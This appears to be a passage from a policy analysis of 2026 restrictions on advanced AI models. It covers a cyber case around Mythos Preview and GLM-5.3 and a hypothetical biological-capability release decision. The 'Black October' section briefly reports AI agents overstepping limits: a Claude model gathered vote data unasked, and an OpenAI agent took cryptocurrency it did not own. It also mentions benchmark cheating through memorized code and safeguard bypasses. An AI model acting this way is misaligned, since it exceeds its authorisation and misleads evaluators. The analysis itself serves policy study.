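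| Found to be real and in the top two grades | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The last two rows include flaws that maintainers asked to receive unchecked, 175 of which the model had rated high or critical. If the unchecked flaws are genuine as often as the checked ones, the 6,202 include nearly 3,900 serious flaws. Maintainers had patched about 2% of those by day 45. They had reportedly patched 97 of the 1,596 flaws of all severities that Anthropic had disclosed.

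Anthropic said the number was low because most maintainers were still early in their 90-day disclosure period, some patch flaws without announcing it, and many were overloaded. It concluded that people's capacity to check, report and fix flaws, rather than the search for them, now limited progress. The same thing happens in the earlier example of a software company that finds 100 flaws a week and can test fixes for 10.

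Anthropic's two-week average for fixing a serious flaw is too low because it can cover only flaws that maintainers had already patched. A rough correction assumes that Anthropic reported the 530 flaws at an even pace over the 45 days. The 455 unpatched flaws would then have waited about 22.5 days each, while the 75 patched ones waited an average of 14 days. Dividing the total wait of about 11,300 days by the 75 patches gives an average of about 150 days, which is a μ of 2.4 a year.

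At that rate, maintainers would patch 48% of the flaws reported on day 45 by the time GLM-5.3's weights came out. The true share may be higher, because maintainers working to a deadline patch more as it approaches. It may be lower, because Anthropic had been scanning for a few months and probably reported some of the flaws before April 7. Users would then have to install the patches.

The May figures cover the first third of the window. When Anthropic's researchers defended the restriction on September 29, they repeated the total of more than 10,000 flaws found. The number of those flaws that defenders had fixed by August 28 would be more useful for judging the delay.

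### Whether Mythos Preview was needed to find the flaws

Mythos Preview does not account for all the flaws found during the window. Epoch AI counted publicly recorded flaws of high or critical severity at 21 large organizations. In April the count was 142% above the 2025 average, and in May it was 262% above. Epoch AI notes that a sharp rise in spending could explain much of the increase, since Project Glasswing paid for a great deal of searching that had not been funded before. Flaws also take time to reach the public record, so defenders may have found some of the flaws recorded in April with older models.

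The maintainers of cURL, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, had already scanned it with several AI tools when Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model was a large advance in turning flaws into attacks, but that its advantage in finding them was less clear. However, Mythos Preview's reports contained fewer false alarms than those of earlier models, which matters when checking reports is the slow stage.

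Defenders also did much of their work with public models. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched its scanning product, Claude Security, customers used it with Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. They were mostly fixing their own code, so they did not have to wait for volunteers. Although they were not using Mythos Preview, the announcement of Project Glasswing may have prompted some of them to look for flaws.

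If older models can find most of the flaws, defenders outside Project Glasswing lost less by not having access to Mythos Preview. But the restriction also gave less protection, because attackers could find more of the flaws with older models during the window.

### How close GLM-5.3 came

The window closed on August 28 only if GLM-5.3 was an adequate substitute for Mythos Preview, and evaluators reached different answers.

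GLM-5.3 came closest to Mythos Preview at writing attacks. In Anthropic's test, the two models produced 50 and 56 working attacks in 410 attempts each, success rates of 12% and 14%. If the models were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about half the time. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, concludes that models similar to Mythos Preview have now reached malicious actors and that GLM-5.3's safeguards are too weak to limit misuse meaningfully. *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code was more than double its predecessor's.

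GLM-5.3 was further behind on long attacks. It completed only 3 of Irregular's 13 scenarios at least once, so even if it had completed those three on every run, it would have finished only 23% of its runs. Mythos Preview had finished 29% of its runs on Irregular's benchmark. The comparison is approximate because the set of scenarios may have changed between the two tests. AsiaOne reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, though the scenarios were not identical.

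Tests may overstate GLM-5.3's skill at finding software flaws. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that memorized code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that the researchers examined. A model that remembers the original code can notice what was changed, but that memory doesn't help an attacker find a flaw that has always been in a program.

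CAISI and Epoch AI disagree about whether the window had closed by August 28. CAISI estimates a lag of about four months, which counts back from August to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. By that estimate, the window closed on August 28. Epoch AI estimates a lag of six to seven months, which counts back to January or February. By that estimate, an open-weight model as good as Mythos Preview had still not arrived by August 28.

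A planner can use different dates for different kinds of harm. For attacks on browsers, the date should be August 28, since Epoch AI's Firefox experiment showed that GLM-5.3 was good enough. A planner could reasonably use a later date for unaided takeovers of large company networks.

### Black October

For more than a month after the release, little happened in public that anyone could trace to GLM-5.3. Then came a month that security experts called "Black October". *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’* (Lake, 2026) describes a wave of incidents disclosed by AI developers, companies and government agencies. The incidents were of several kinds, and only some were the harm that the restriction was supposed to delay.

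Defenders found the most prominent flaws. Researchers using AI models discovered a pair, known as php2shell, that had been in PHP for about ten years. PHP is the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. On October 21, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said it had not yet seen anyone exploit the flaws. On October 26, it added them to its catalog of flaws under attack and gave federal civilian agencies three days to fix their systems. Attackers therefore needed days to start exploiting the flaws, while the median organization in Verizon's data took 43 days to fully fix a flaw in that catalog.

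Other incidents were attacks from the start. From late September to early October, a hacker used ARTEX, an AI agent made for testing defenses, in a major attack. On October 29 the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals because hackers were suspected of stealing billions. Cryptocurrency firms had suffered large thefts long before these models existed, so the Binance case is weak evidence about AI.

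A third group of incidents involved no attacker. A Claude model working on a statistics project for Anthropic collected vote totals from a public data site in Georgia without being asked to. An OpenAI research agent took cryptocurrency from a wallet it did not own, on a test network where the coins had little value. These were failures to control AI systems, and restricting who may use Mythos Preview would not have delayed them. Human error caused some of the other incidents.

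The php2shell flaws are the most useful evidence from the episode for judging the restriction. Defenders had searched important software with Mythos Preview for 143 days, yet these two serious flaws in one of the most widely used programs were still there in October. Z.ai's claims about its own models also suggest that many flaws remained. It said that by August 14 they had found more than 2,400, over 1,000 of them high or critical, including some in the Linux kernel. Some may duplicate flaws that Project Glasswing had already found, but defenders clearly had not found them all. The repairs made during the window could therefore prevent only attacks that would have used the repaired flaws.

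In April, Chmura (2026) predicted in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* that attackers would exploit more known but unpatched flaws over the following months. Php2shell fits the prediction, but it is only one famous case, and showing a rise requires counts of such attacks from before and after.

### How much delay the restriction caused

The 143 days are only the lag with the restriction, and the delay also depends on what Anthropic would have done instead.

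Compared with publishing the weights in April, the restriction delayed anyone with enough processors by the full 143 days. But Anthropic does not publish the weights of its Claude models, so its realistic alternative was to sell Mythos Preview to everybody with the safeguards it had at the time. In May, Anthropic described those safeguards as too weak to prevent serious misuse.

The restriction did little to delay a group that needed its own copy of a model, compared with public sale, because that group had to wait for an open-weight model either way. It added delay only to the extent that Z.ai would have caught up sooner by training on Mythos Preview's answers.

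The restriction caused a much longer delay for people willing to use Anthropic's service. If a criminal group could have bypassed Mythos Preview's safeguards in April as quickly as Amazon researchers bypassed some of Fable 5's, and then bypassed Fable 5's just as quickly in June, the restriction delayed the group by the 63 days between the two releases. If Fable 5's safeguards held against the group, the delay lasted about 140 days, until GLM-5.3 arrived.

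Applying the one-off model to those delays gives a rough upper estimate of the benefit. With the μ of 2.4 calculated from Anthropic's figures, maintainers would patch 34% of the flaws they knew about on April 7 within 63 days, and 61% within 140 days. But Anthropic had reported only about one in seven of the likely serious open-source flaws by day 45, and a patch protects nobody until users install it. The delay therefore probably removed a much smaller share of the flaws' potential harm than either percentage. Partners fixing their own products may have done far better, as Mozilla did.

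At a μ of 2.4, Z.ai's two-week hold on GLM-5.3 was long enough to patch about 9% of the flaws already reported. Selected security partners had early access to the model during the hold, so they may have found and reported some new flaws, but few fixes for those could have reached users before it ended.

### The argument over the head start

Fasano and colleagues credit the restriction with giving defenders a head start before malicious actors had similar models. This is true in a narrow sense, since Mozilla shipped its 271 fixes months before GLM-5.3 existed. It is harder to estimate how much damage attackers would have done without the restriction.

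Nathan Lambert argued on October 6 that the delay had not mattered much. If the weights of Mythos had become public in April, he wrote, the result would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". He thought there would have been more security incidents but that the world would have been more or less fine. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold, and more than a month later there was little public sign that much had changed. He also pointed out that people who warned about open weights had in effect made a falsifiable prediction.

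*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) collects some of the strong warnings from April. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said that the model would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, predicted chaos. Anthropic was more careful, and wrote that the fallout from the spread of such abilities "could be severe".

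A quiet September is weak support for Lambert's claim about April. Only 39 days had passed when he wrote. If criminals need three months on average to build a new model into a serious attack, and they succeed at a constant rate, any one group has a 65% chance of not having launched an attack after 39 days. Defenders had also used their head start to fix some of the most exposed software, so the quiet could be a result of the restriction that Lambert thought unnecessary.

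The second reason is weaker if defenders fixed few flaws during the window, which would help Lambert's case. The internet of September would then have been much like the internet of April, making September a better guide to what an open release in April would have done. Anthropic's supporters cannot easily argue both that patching was badly behind and that patching explains the quiet. Knowing how many flaws defenders had fixed by August 28 would help settle the dispute.

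On October 30, after php2shell and the other October disclosures, Lambert still largely stood by his earlier argument, but he was nervous about it and no longer sure "fine" was the right word. He now expected the industry to be forced into a costly change in how it maintains software. He still thought harm requires several things to go wrong together. In Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, for example, an attacker would still have had to get victims to visit a hostile website. He also noted that the trouble so far had mostly affected companies that run large digital products and had not brought down public infrastructure.

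Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* supports a similar conclusion with a different argument, based on which dangers require action before any harm appears. A hostile superintelligence would hide its intentions until it was ready, so waiting for evidence would be foolish. Criminals who hack with open-weight models do their damage in public, a little at a time, so society can respond as the losses grow. This argument works for ordinary theft and extortion, but less well if one attack can spread across a large share of the internet in a day. It also leaves the problem that nobody can recall the weights once the losses have appeared.

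Other critics accept that these models are dangerous but doubt that restricting access is the right response. One Lawfare article argued that limiting such models to an approved group for 90 days probably would not achieve as much as people hoped. Another argued that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone can run a Mythos-class model on a desktop computer, and should focus on securing systems. The Stimson Center called the current approach excessive and likely to harm security in the long run. None of these arguments shows that the 143 days were useless. The Lawfare articles imply that the time was worth little unless somebody used it to secure systems, and the May figures show that this work was going slowly for open-source software.

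### Which results belong to the delay

In April, a better model appeared, Anthropic paid for a large amount of searching for flaws, and most people could not use the model. Only the last of these was the restriction. Anthropic could have given defenders the same $100 million in free use while also selling the model to the public, and defenders would have found much the same flaws. The restriction gave them time to fix those flaws while fewer attackers had an equivalent model.

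| Result | Due to the delay? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 271 fixes in Firefox 150 | Partly | The fixes shipped before an equivalent open-weight model existed, but Mozilla might have found some of the flaws with older models |
| 75 patches to serious open-source flaws by May 22 | Partly | The same reasoning applies, and the number is small |
| More than 10,000 flaws found by partners | Only those fixed in time | Finding a flaw does not protect anyone |
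| More than 2,100 flaws patched with Claude Security | Hardly | Customers used a public model |
| Few serious attacks traced to GLM-5.3 in September | Unknown | Attackers may have needed more time, or the model may be less dangerous than people feared |
| Php2shell | No | Researchers found the flaws after the window |

Researchers could learn more about the unknown entry by running GLM-5.3 on old versions of open-source programs, which remain available. They can test a program as it stood on April 7 and again as it stood on August 28. Suppose GLM-5.3 can build attacks on 40 flaws in the April version, and 25 of those flaws are gone by August. The benefit of the delay is that an attacker who had to wait for GLM-5.3 lost the chance to exploit those 25 flaws.

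The same test can separate the effect of the delay from that of Project Glasswing. Suppose the program's maintainers had typically removed 10 such flaws in earlier 143-day periods. Ordinary maintenance would account for 10 of the 25 removed flaws, and the extra searching and repair in 2026 for the other 15. Researchers would also need to count the flaws that GLM-5.3 can attack in the August version. If new code had added 25 flaws, attackers would have as many openings as before, and the delay would mostly have postponed their attacks. Researchers would have to check whether the model had memorized the code too, since a model that saw the fixes in training would find the old flaws too easily.

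Project Glasswing's expansion allows another comparison, because the first 50 organizations had the model for the whole window and those added in June had it for little more than half. If early access helped, attackers should have exploited fewer flaws in the first group's products after August than those products' past records would predict, and the improvement should be smaller in the second group. The comparison has to be with each group's own past because Anthropic did not choose the groups at random, and companies such as Amazon and Apple would have had stronger defenses even without early access.

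Future restrictions would be easier to judge if developers regularly published a few numbers. The Lawfare article that doubted the 90-day hold suggested reporting how many unknown flaws each new model finds, how severe they are, whether the totals are rising, whether vendors are patching them, and how well older and open-weight models do at the same task. For Mythos Preview, the most valuable addition would be how many of the flaws found through Glasswing had been fixed, and how many of those fixes users had installed, by the day GLM-5.3's weights appeared.

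## Putting the estimates together: a worked decision on a biological capability

Suppose a developer has finished a model that could help novices with dangerous biology. It could sell the model online today, with a narrow filter that lets professional biologists work, and publish the weights in six months, giving everyone full access. Or it could publish the weights in 18 months and, until then, have its online service refuse nearly all biology requests except those from vetted organizations. The case and its numbers are invented, but developers faced similar choices in 2026.

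### How much models help novices

The largest laboratory trial found little effect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025, with safety filters off. The participants spent eight weeks on tasks that represented the work a misuser would have to do. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

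Models help much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks experts had attempted.

One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work depends on skills that people learn only by practice, but bad advice also played a part. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the conversations from the 2025 trial and found that the models had often been wrong. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the most damaging mistakes, so the advice has improved, but measuring whether novices now succeed would take a new trial. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), from the same biosecurity organization,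 SecureBio, warns against treating inexperience as protection, arguing that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills.

A planner needs to know the extra harm that a model makes possible, which is proportional to the ratio minus one. A ratio of 1.42 adds 0.42 successes for every success that would have happened anyway, and a ratio of 4.16 adds 3.16, or 7.5 times as many. The two studies measured different things, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cautions against comparing such estimates directly. Still, the difference suggests how uncertain the size of the danger is.

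### What developers do now

*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help. In its assessment of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one.

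Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a choice like the one in the example. The company launched Fable 5 with a filter that sent almost all biology requests to a weaker model. Holding back the whole model until the filter improved would have delayed access for everyone by weeks or months. An update in August cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85%, but Fable 5 still refused requests for professional biology and drug development. Organizations doing biomedical research can now apply for the less restricted Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

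Blocking one subject does much less harm than withholding a product, but the harm falls on people doing valuable work. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that its models did well at tasks from early drug development while the company's most capable general model was refusing such work. A broad filter can also slow the people who build defenses, many of whom need help with ordinary biology.

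### The calculation

The calculation uses the one-off model from earlier, harm = 100·e^(−μa), where a is the access date in years. At a deployment rate μ of 0.5, it takes about 17 months for defenses to cover half of what is exposed. The American DNA screening rule took 18 months to start, so 0.5 may be optimistic.

Without the restriction, everyone gains access after half a year:

100·e^(−0.5 × 0.5) = 77.9.

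With the restriction, the bound actors wait 1.5 years. For them the figure is 100·e^(−0.5 × 1.5) = 47.2. Everyone else finds a substitute after half a year, as before. If bound actors account for 60% of the harm, the total is

0.6 × 47.2 + 0.4 × 77.9 = 59.5.

The restriction may also slow the defenders. The table shows the effect of a lower μ, then subtracts 5 units for the benefits that legitimate users lose.

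| Share of harm from bound actors | μ | Harm | Harm avoided | Net gain after lost benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 0.5 | 77.9 | – | – |
| 60% | 0.5 | 59.5 | 18.4 | 13.4 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 65.7 | 12.2 | 7.2 |
| 20% | 0.5 | 71.8 | 6.1 | 1.1 |
| 20% | 0.4 | 76.5 | 1.4 | −3.6 |
| 20% | 0.35 | 79.0 | −1.1 | −6.1 |

In the last row, the restriction does more harm than good even before counting lost benefits. Attackers with substitutes strike on the same day as they would have without it, but they find 84% of the targets unprotected instead of 78%. Delaying the other attackers doesn't help enough to make up for this.

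That result depends on when the defenders slow down. The filter in the example starts today, six months before anyone can misuse the model. If defenders kept full access for those six months and μ fell to 0.35 only afterward, harm in the last row would be 73.3 instead of 79.0. The developer should therefore admit defenders before it switches on the filter.

The calculation also leaves out displacement to less careful developers, which could add to the harm.

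### The break-even point

The lost benefits are measured in units of harm, so their dollar value depends on how much harm unprotected release would cause. If the expected harm is $10 billion, 5 units are worth $500 million. A planner who doubts the $10 billion figure can instead calculate the expected harm at which a restriction that loses $500 million in benefits breaks even. This is about $4 billion if bound actors account for 60% of the harm and μ is 0.4, and about $36 billion if they account for 20%. In the last row of the table, the restriction does not break even at any level of harm.

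The same test applies to the bound actors. This table shows the smallest share of the harm that must come from them for the restriction to be worthwhile.

| μ under the restriction | No lost benefits | 5 units lost | 10 units lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Any share | 16% | 33% |
| 0.4 | 15% | 33% | 52% |
| 0.35 | 24% | 45% | 65% |

Harm avoided rises linearly with this share, so a planner who is unsure of it can use the average. Someone who thinks 60% and 20% are equally likely should use 40%. With a 40% share, a μ of 0.4 and 5 units lost, the net gain is 1.8 units, which is a weak case for restricting. If vetted access keeps μ at 0.5, the gain rises to 7.3. In this example, keeping the defenders at full speed adds 5.5 units, more than the entire cost to legitimate users.

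### What can be measured before deciding

Whether the restriction helps or hurts depends on the share of the harm that comes from the actors it binds, how much it slows defenses, and how large the lost benefits are relative to the danger.

The slowdown is the easiest estimate to measure. The developer can give the model to a few screening firms and public health laboratories, time a typical job with and without it, and ask what share of their schedule that job takes up. Records of earlier projects give the starting value of μ. Counts of refused requests and rejected applicants give a rough idea of the lost benefits.

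The bound actors' share is harder to estimate because it depends on who would attack and what else they could use. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends reporting a model's help separately for different groups. Lone actors mostly gain information and are still limited by their skills, while organized groups can pool people and equipment. States gain less relative to what they can already do, though even a modest gain could matter more in their hands.

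A restriction binds a well-funded group as well as novices if no equivalent model exists. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discusses five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. These cases don't settle which groups are bound or show that novices are harmless, because a company can report only the misuse it notices among its own users.

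A trial can measure the part that depends on substitutes. Researchers would compare novices who have only the internet, novices with the best open-weight model, and novices with the restricted model. If the last two groups do equally well, the restriction holds back few novices. The trial would need about 350 people per group, compared with 77 in the 2025 trial, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 6% to 12% at the usual 5% significance level. Measuring partial progress would take fewer people but would be a less direct guide to harm.

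### Terms for early access

If the developer goes ahead, it should write the terms before the restriction starts. It should first admit organizations whose work protects other people. OpenAI has a program of this kind for GPT-Rosalind, its model for life sciences research. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* lists a company that screens DNA orders, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, CEPI (an international coalition that funds vaccines), and American and allied government agencies.

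An early-access program can easily favor one kind of defense. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into prevention, detection, attribution, readiness, response and longer-term resilience. The developer can check that somebody with early access is working on each area, and recruit people for any that nobody is covering.

The access program should also be open to small organizations. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company, which could exclude a new screening firm. A two-week deadline for decisions and a named person to handle appeals would help.

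Early users should work on the developer's servers and not receive the weights. Bernardi and colleagues point out that Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after the company began giving it to researchers on request. Keeping the model on servers does not remove the risk from insiders, who already have permission to use it. The developer should therefore limit the number of users at each organization and keep records of what they do.

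### Milestones and an expiry date

Each early user should commit to a result, and the developer should publish the combined schedule, with targets based on the deployment rate μ. If μ is 0.5, the share still exposed should fall to 61% a year from now, halfway through the extra delay, and to 47% when the restriction expires. If μ is 0.4, the shares would be 67% and 55%. An outside auditor who finds 67% at the one-year check has six months to find out what is slowing the work.

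No single percentage describes a country's biological defenses, so the schedule needs several. These are possible targets, with invented numbers:

| Time from now | Milestone | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Every early user has access and has named a result | Developer |
| 6 months | Firms handling 70% of DNA orders have tested their screening against the restricted model | Screening firms |
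| 12 months | Those firms have fixed the gaps they found, and government has signed contracts for protective equipment | Screening firms, health ministry |
| 18 months | Firms handling 90% of DNA orders use the improved screening, and half of the equipment has arrived | Screening firms, health ministry |

The developer cannot order a health ministry to buy anything, but it can refuse to begin the restriction until the ministry has named an official and found the money, and it can publicly report missed deadlines.

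The restriction should end on a stated day, 18 months from now, unless someone makes the case for extending it. Vague endings are common. When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 in June 2026 to customers approved by the Trump administration, it said only that it expected broader availability "in the coming weeks" (O'Brien 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). That was tolerable for a restriction lasting weeks, but over 18 months, defenders without a fixed date could keep putting off their work.

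### Ending early

The restriction should also end early if the bound actors gain a substitute. If one appears a year from now, harm is 67.5, so the restriction has avoided 10.3 units instead of 18.4. Keeping the restriction for the remaining six months would avoid no further harm, and legitimate users would lose another 2.5 units.

It is hard to decide what counts as a substitute. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) justifies publishing the weights of its new model, Beam, by comparing its dangers with those of open models already available. Beam scored 48.5% on a test of general molecular biology, well above the 33% reference score for human experts, but ranked only eighth among 13 open models. Kimi K3 ranked first with 59.3%. This is reasonable evidence that Beam added little knowledge that people could not already get. But Reflection AI acknowledges that such a test cannot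 show whether a model would help someone in a laboratory, so a trigger should rest on trials with novices.

Comparing each model only with the latest open ones creates another problem, because every release raises the standard for the next. Ten releases that each help novices 5% more than the one before would raise the help by 63%, even though no single step looked important. The trigger should therefore use a fixed measure, such as the restricted model's results when the restriction began. For example, the restriction could end when outside evaluators find that novices with a freely available model achieve 80% of those results.

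The developer should then lift the filter before it publishes the weights, because it can restore a filter if the evaluators turn out to be wrong, but it cannot recall weights. A second evaluation a month later would be an inexpensive check before publication.

### Extending the restriction

If bound actors account for 60% of the harm and μ is 0.5, they would still do 28.3 units of harm at the expiry date. Extending the restriction for another year causes a loss of 5 units, so the extension breaks even only if defenders protect about 18% of what is still exposed during that year. If half of the bound actors have found substitutes by the expiry date, defenders must protect 35%.

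The evidence for an extension should therefore be a record of recent progress on defenses, a named task that will finish within the extra time, and a new test showing that open models are still well behind. A warning that defenses are not ready is not enough, because it will be most persuasive when nobody has been working on those defenses.

Without milestones, repeated extensions can use up everything the restriction gained. Suppose the first year goes well and produces the net gain of 13.4 units. Officials then extend the deadline without setting new targets, and the defenders turn to other work. Each further year adds no protection and reduces the net gain by 5 units, to 8.4, then 3.4, and then a net loss of 1.6 after the third extension. At every renewal, officials could truthfully say that ending the restriction would expose people to the same danger as it would have the year before.

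Postponement alone does not cover the cost, because if planners discount later harm at 5% a year, postponing 28.3 units for a year is worth only about 1.4. An extension at half the earlier pace would avoid 6.3 units, slightly more than it costs, if all the bound actors were still waiting, but only 3.1 if half of them had found another model.
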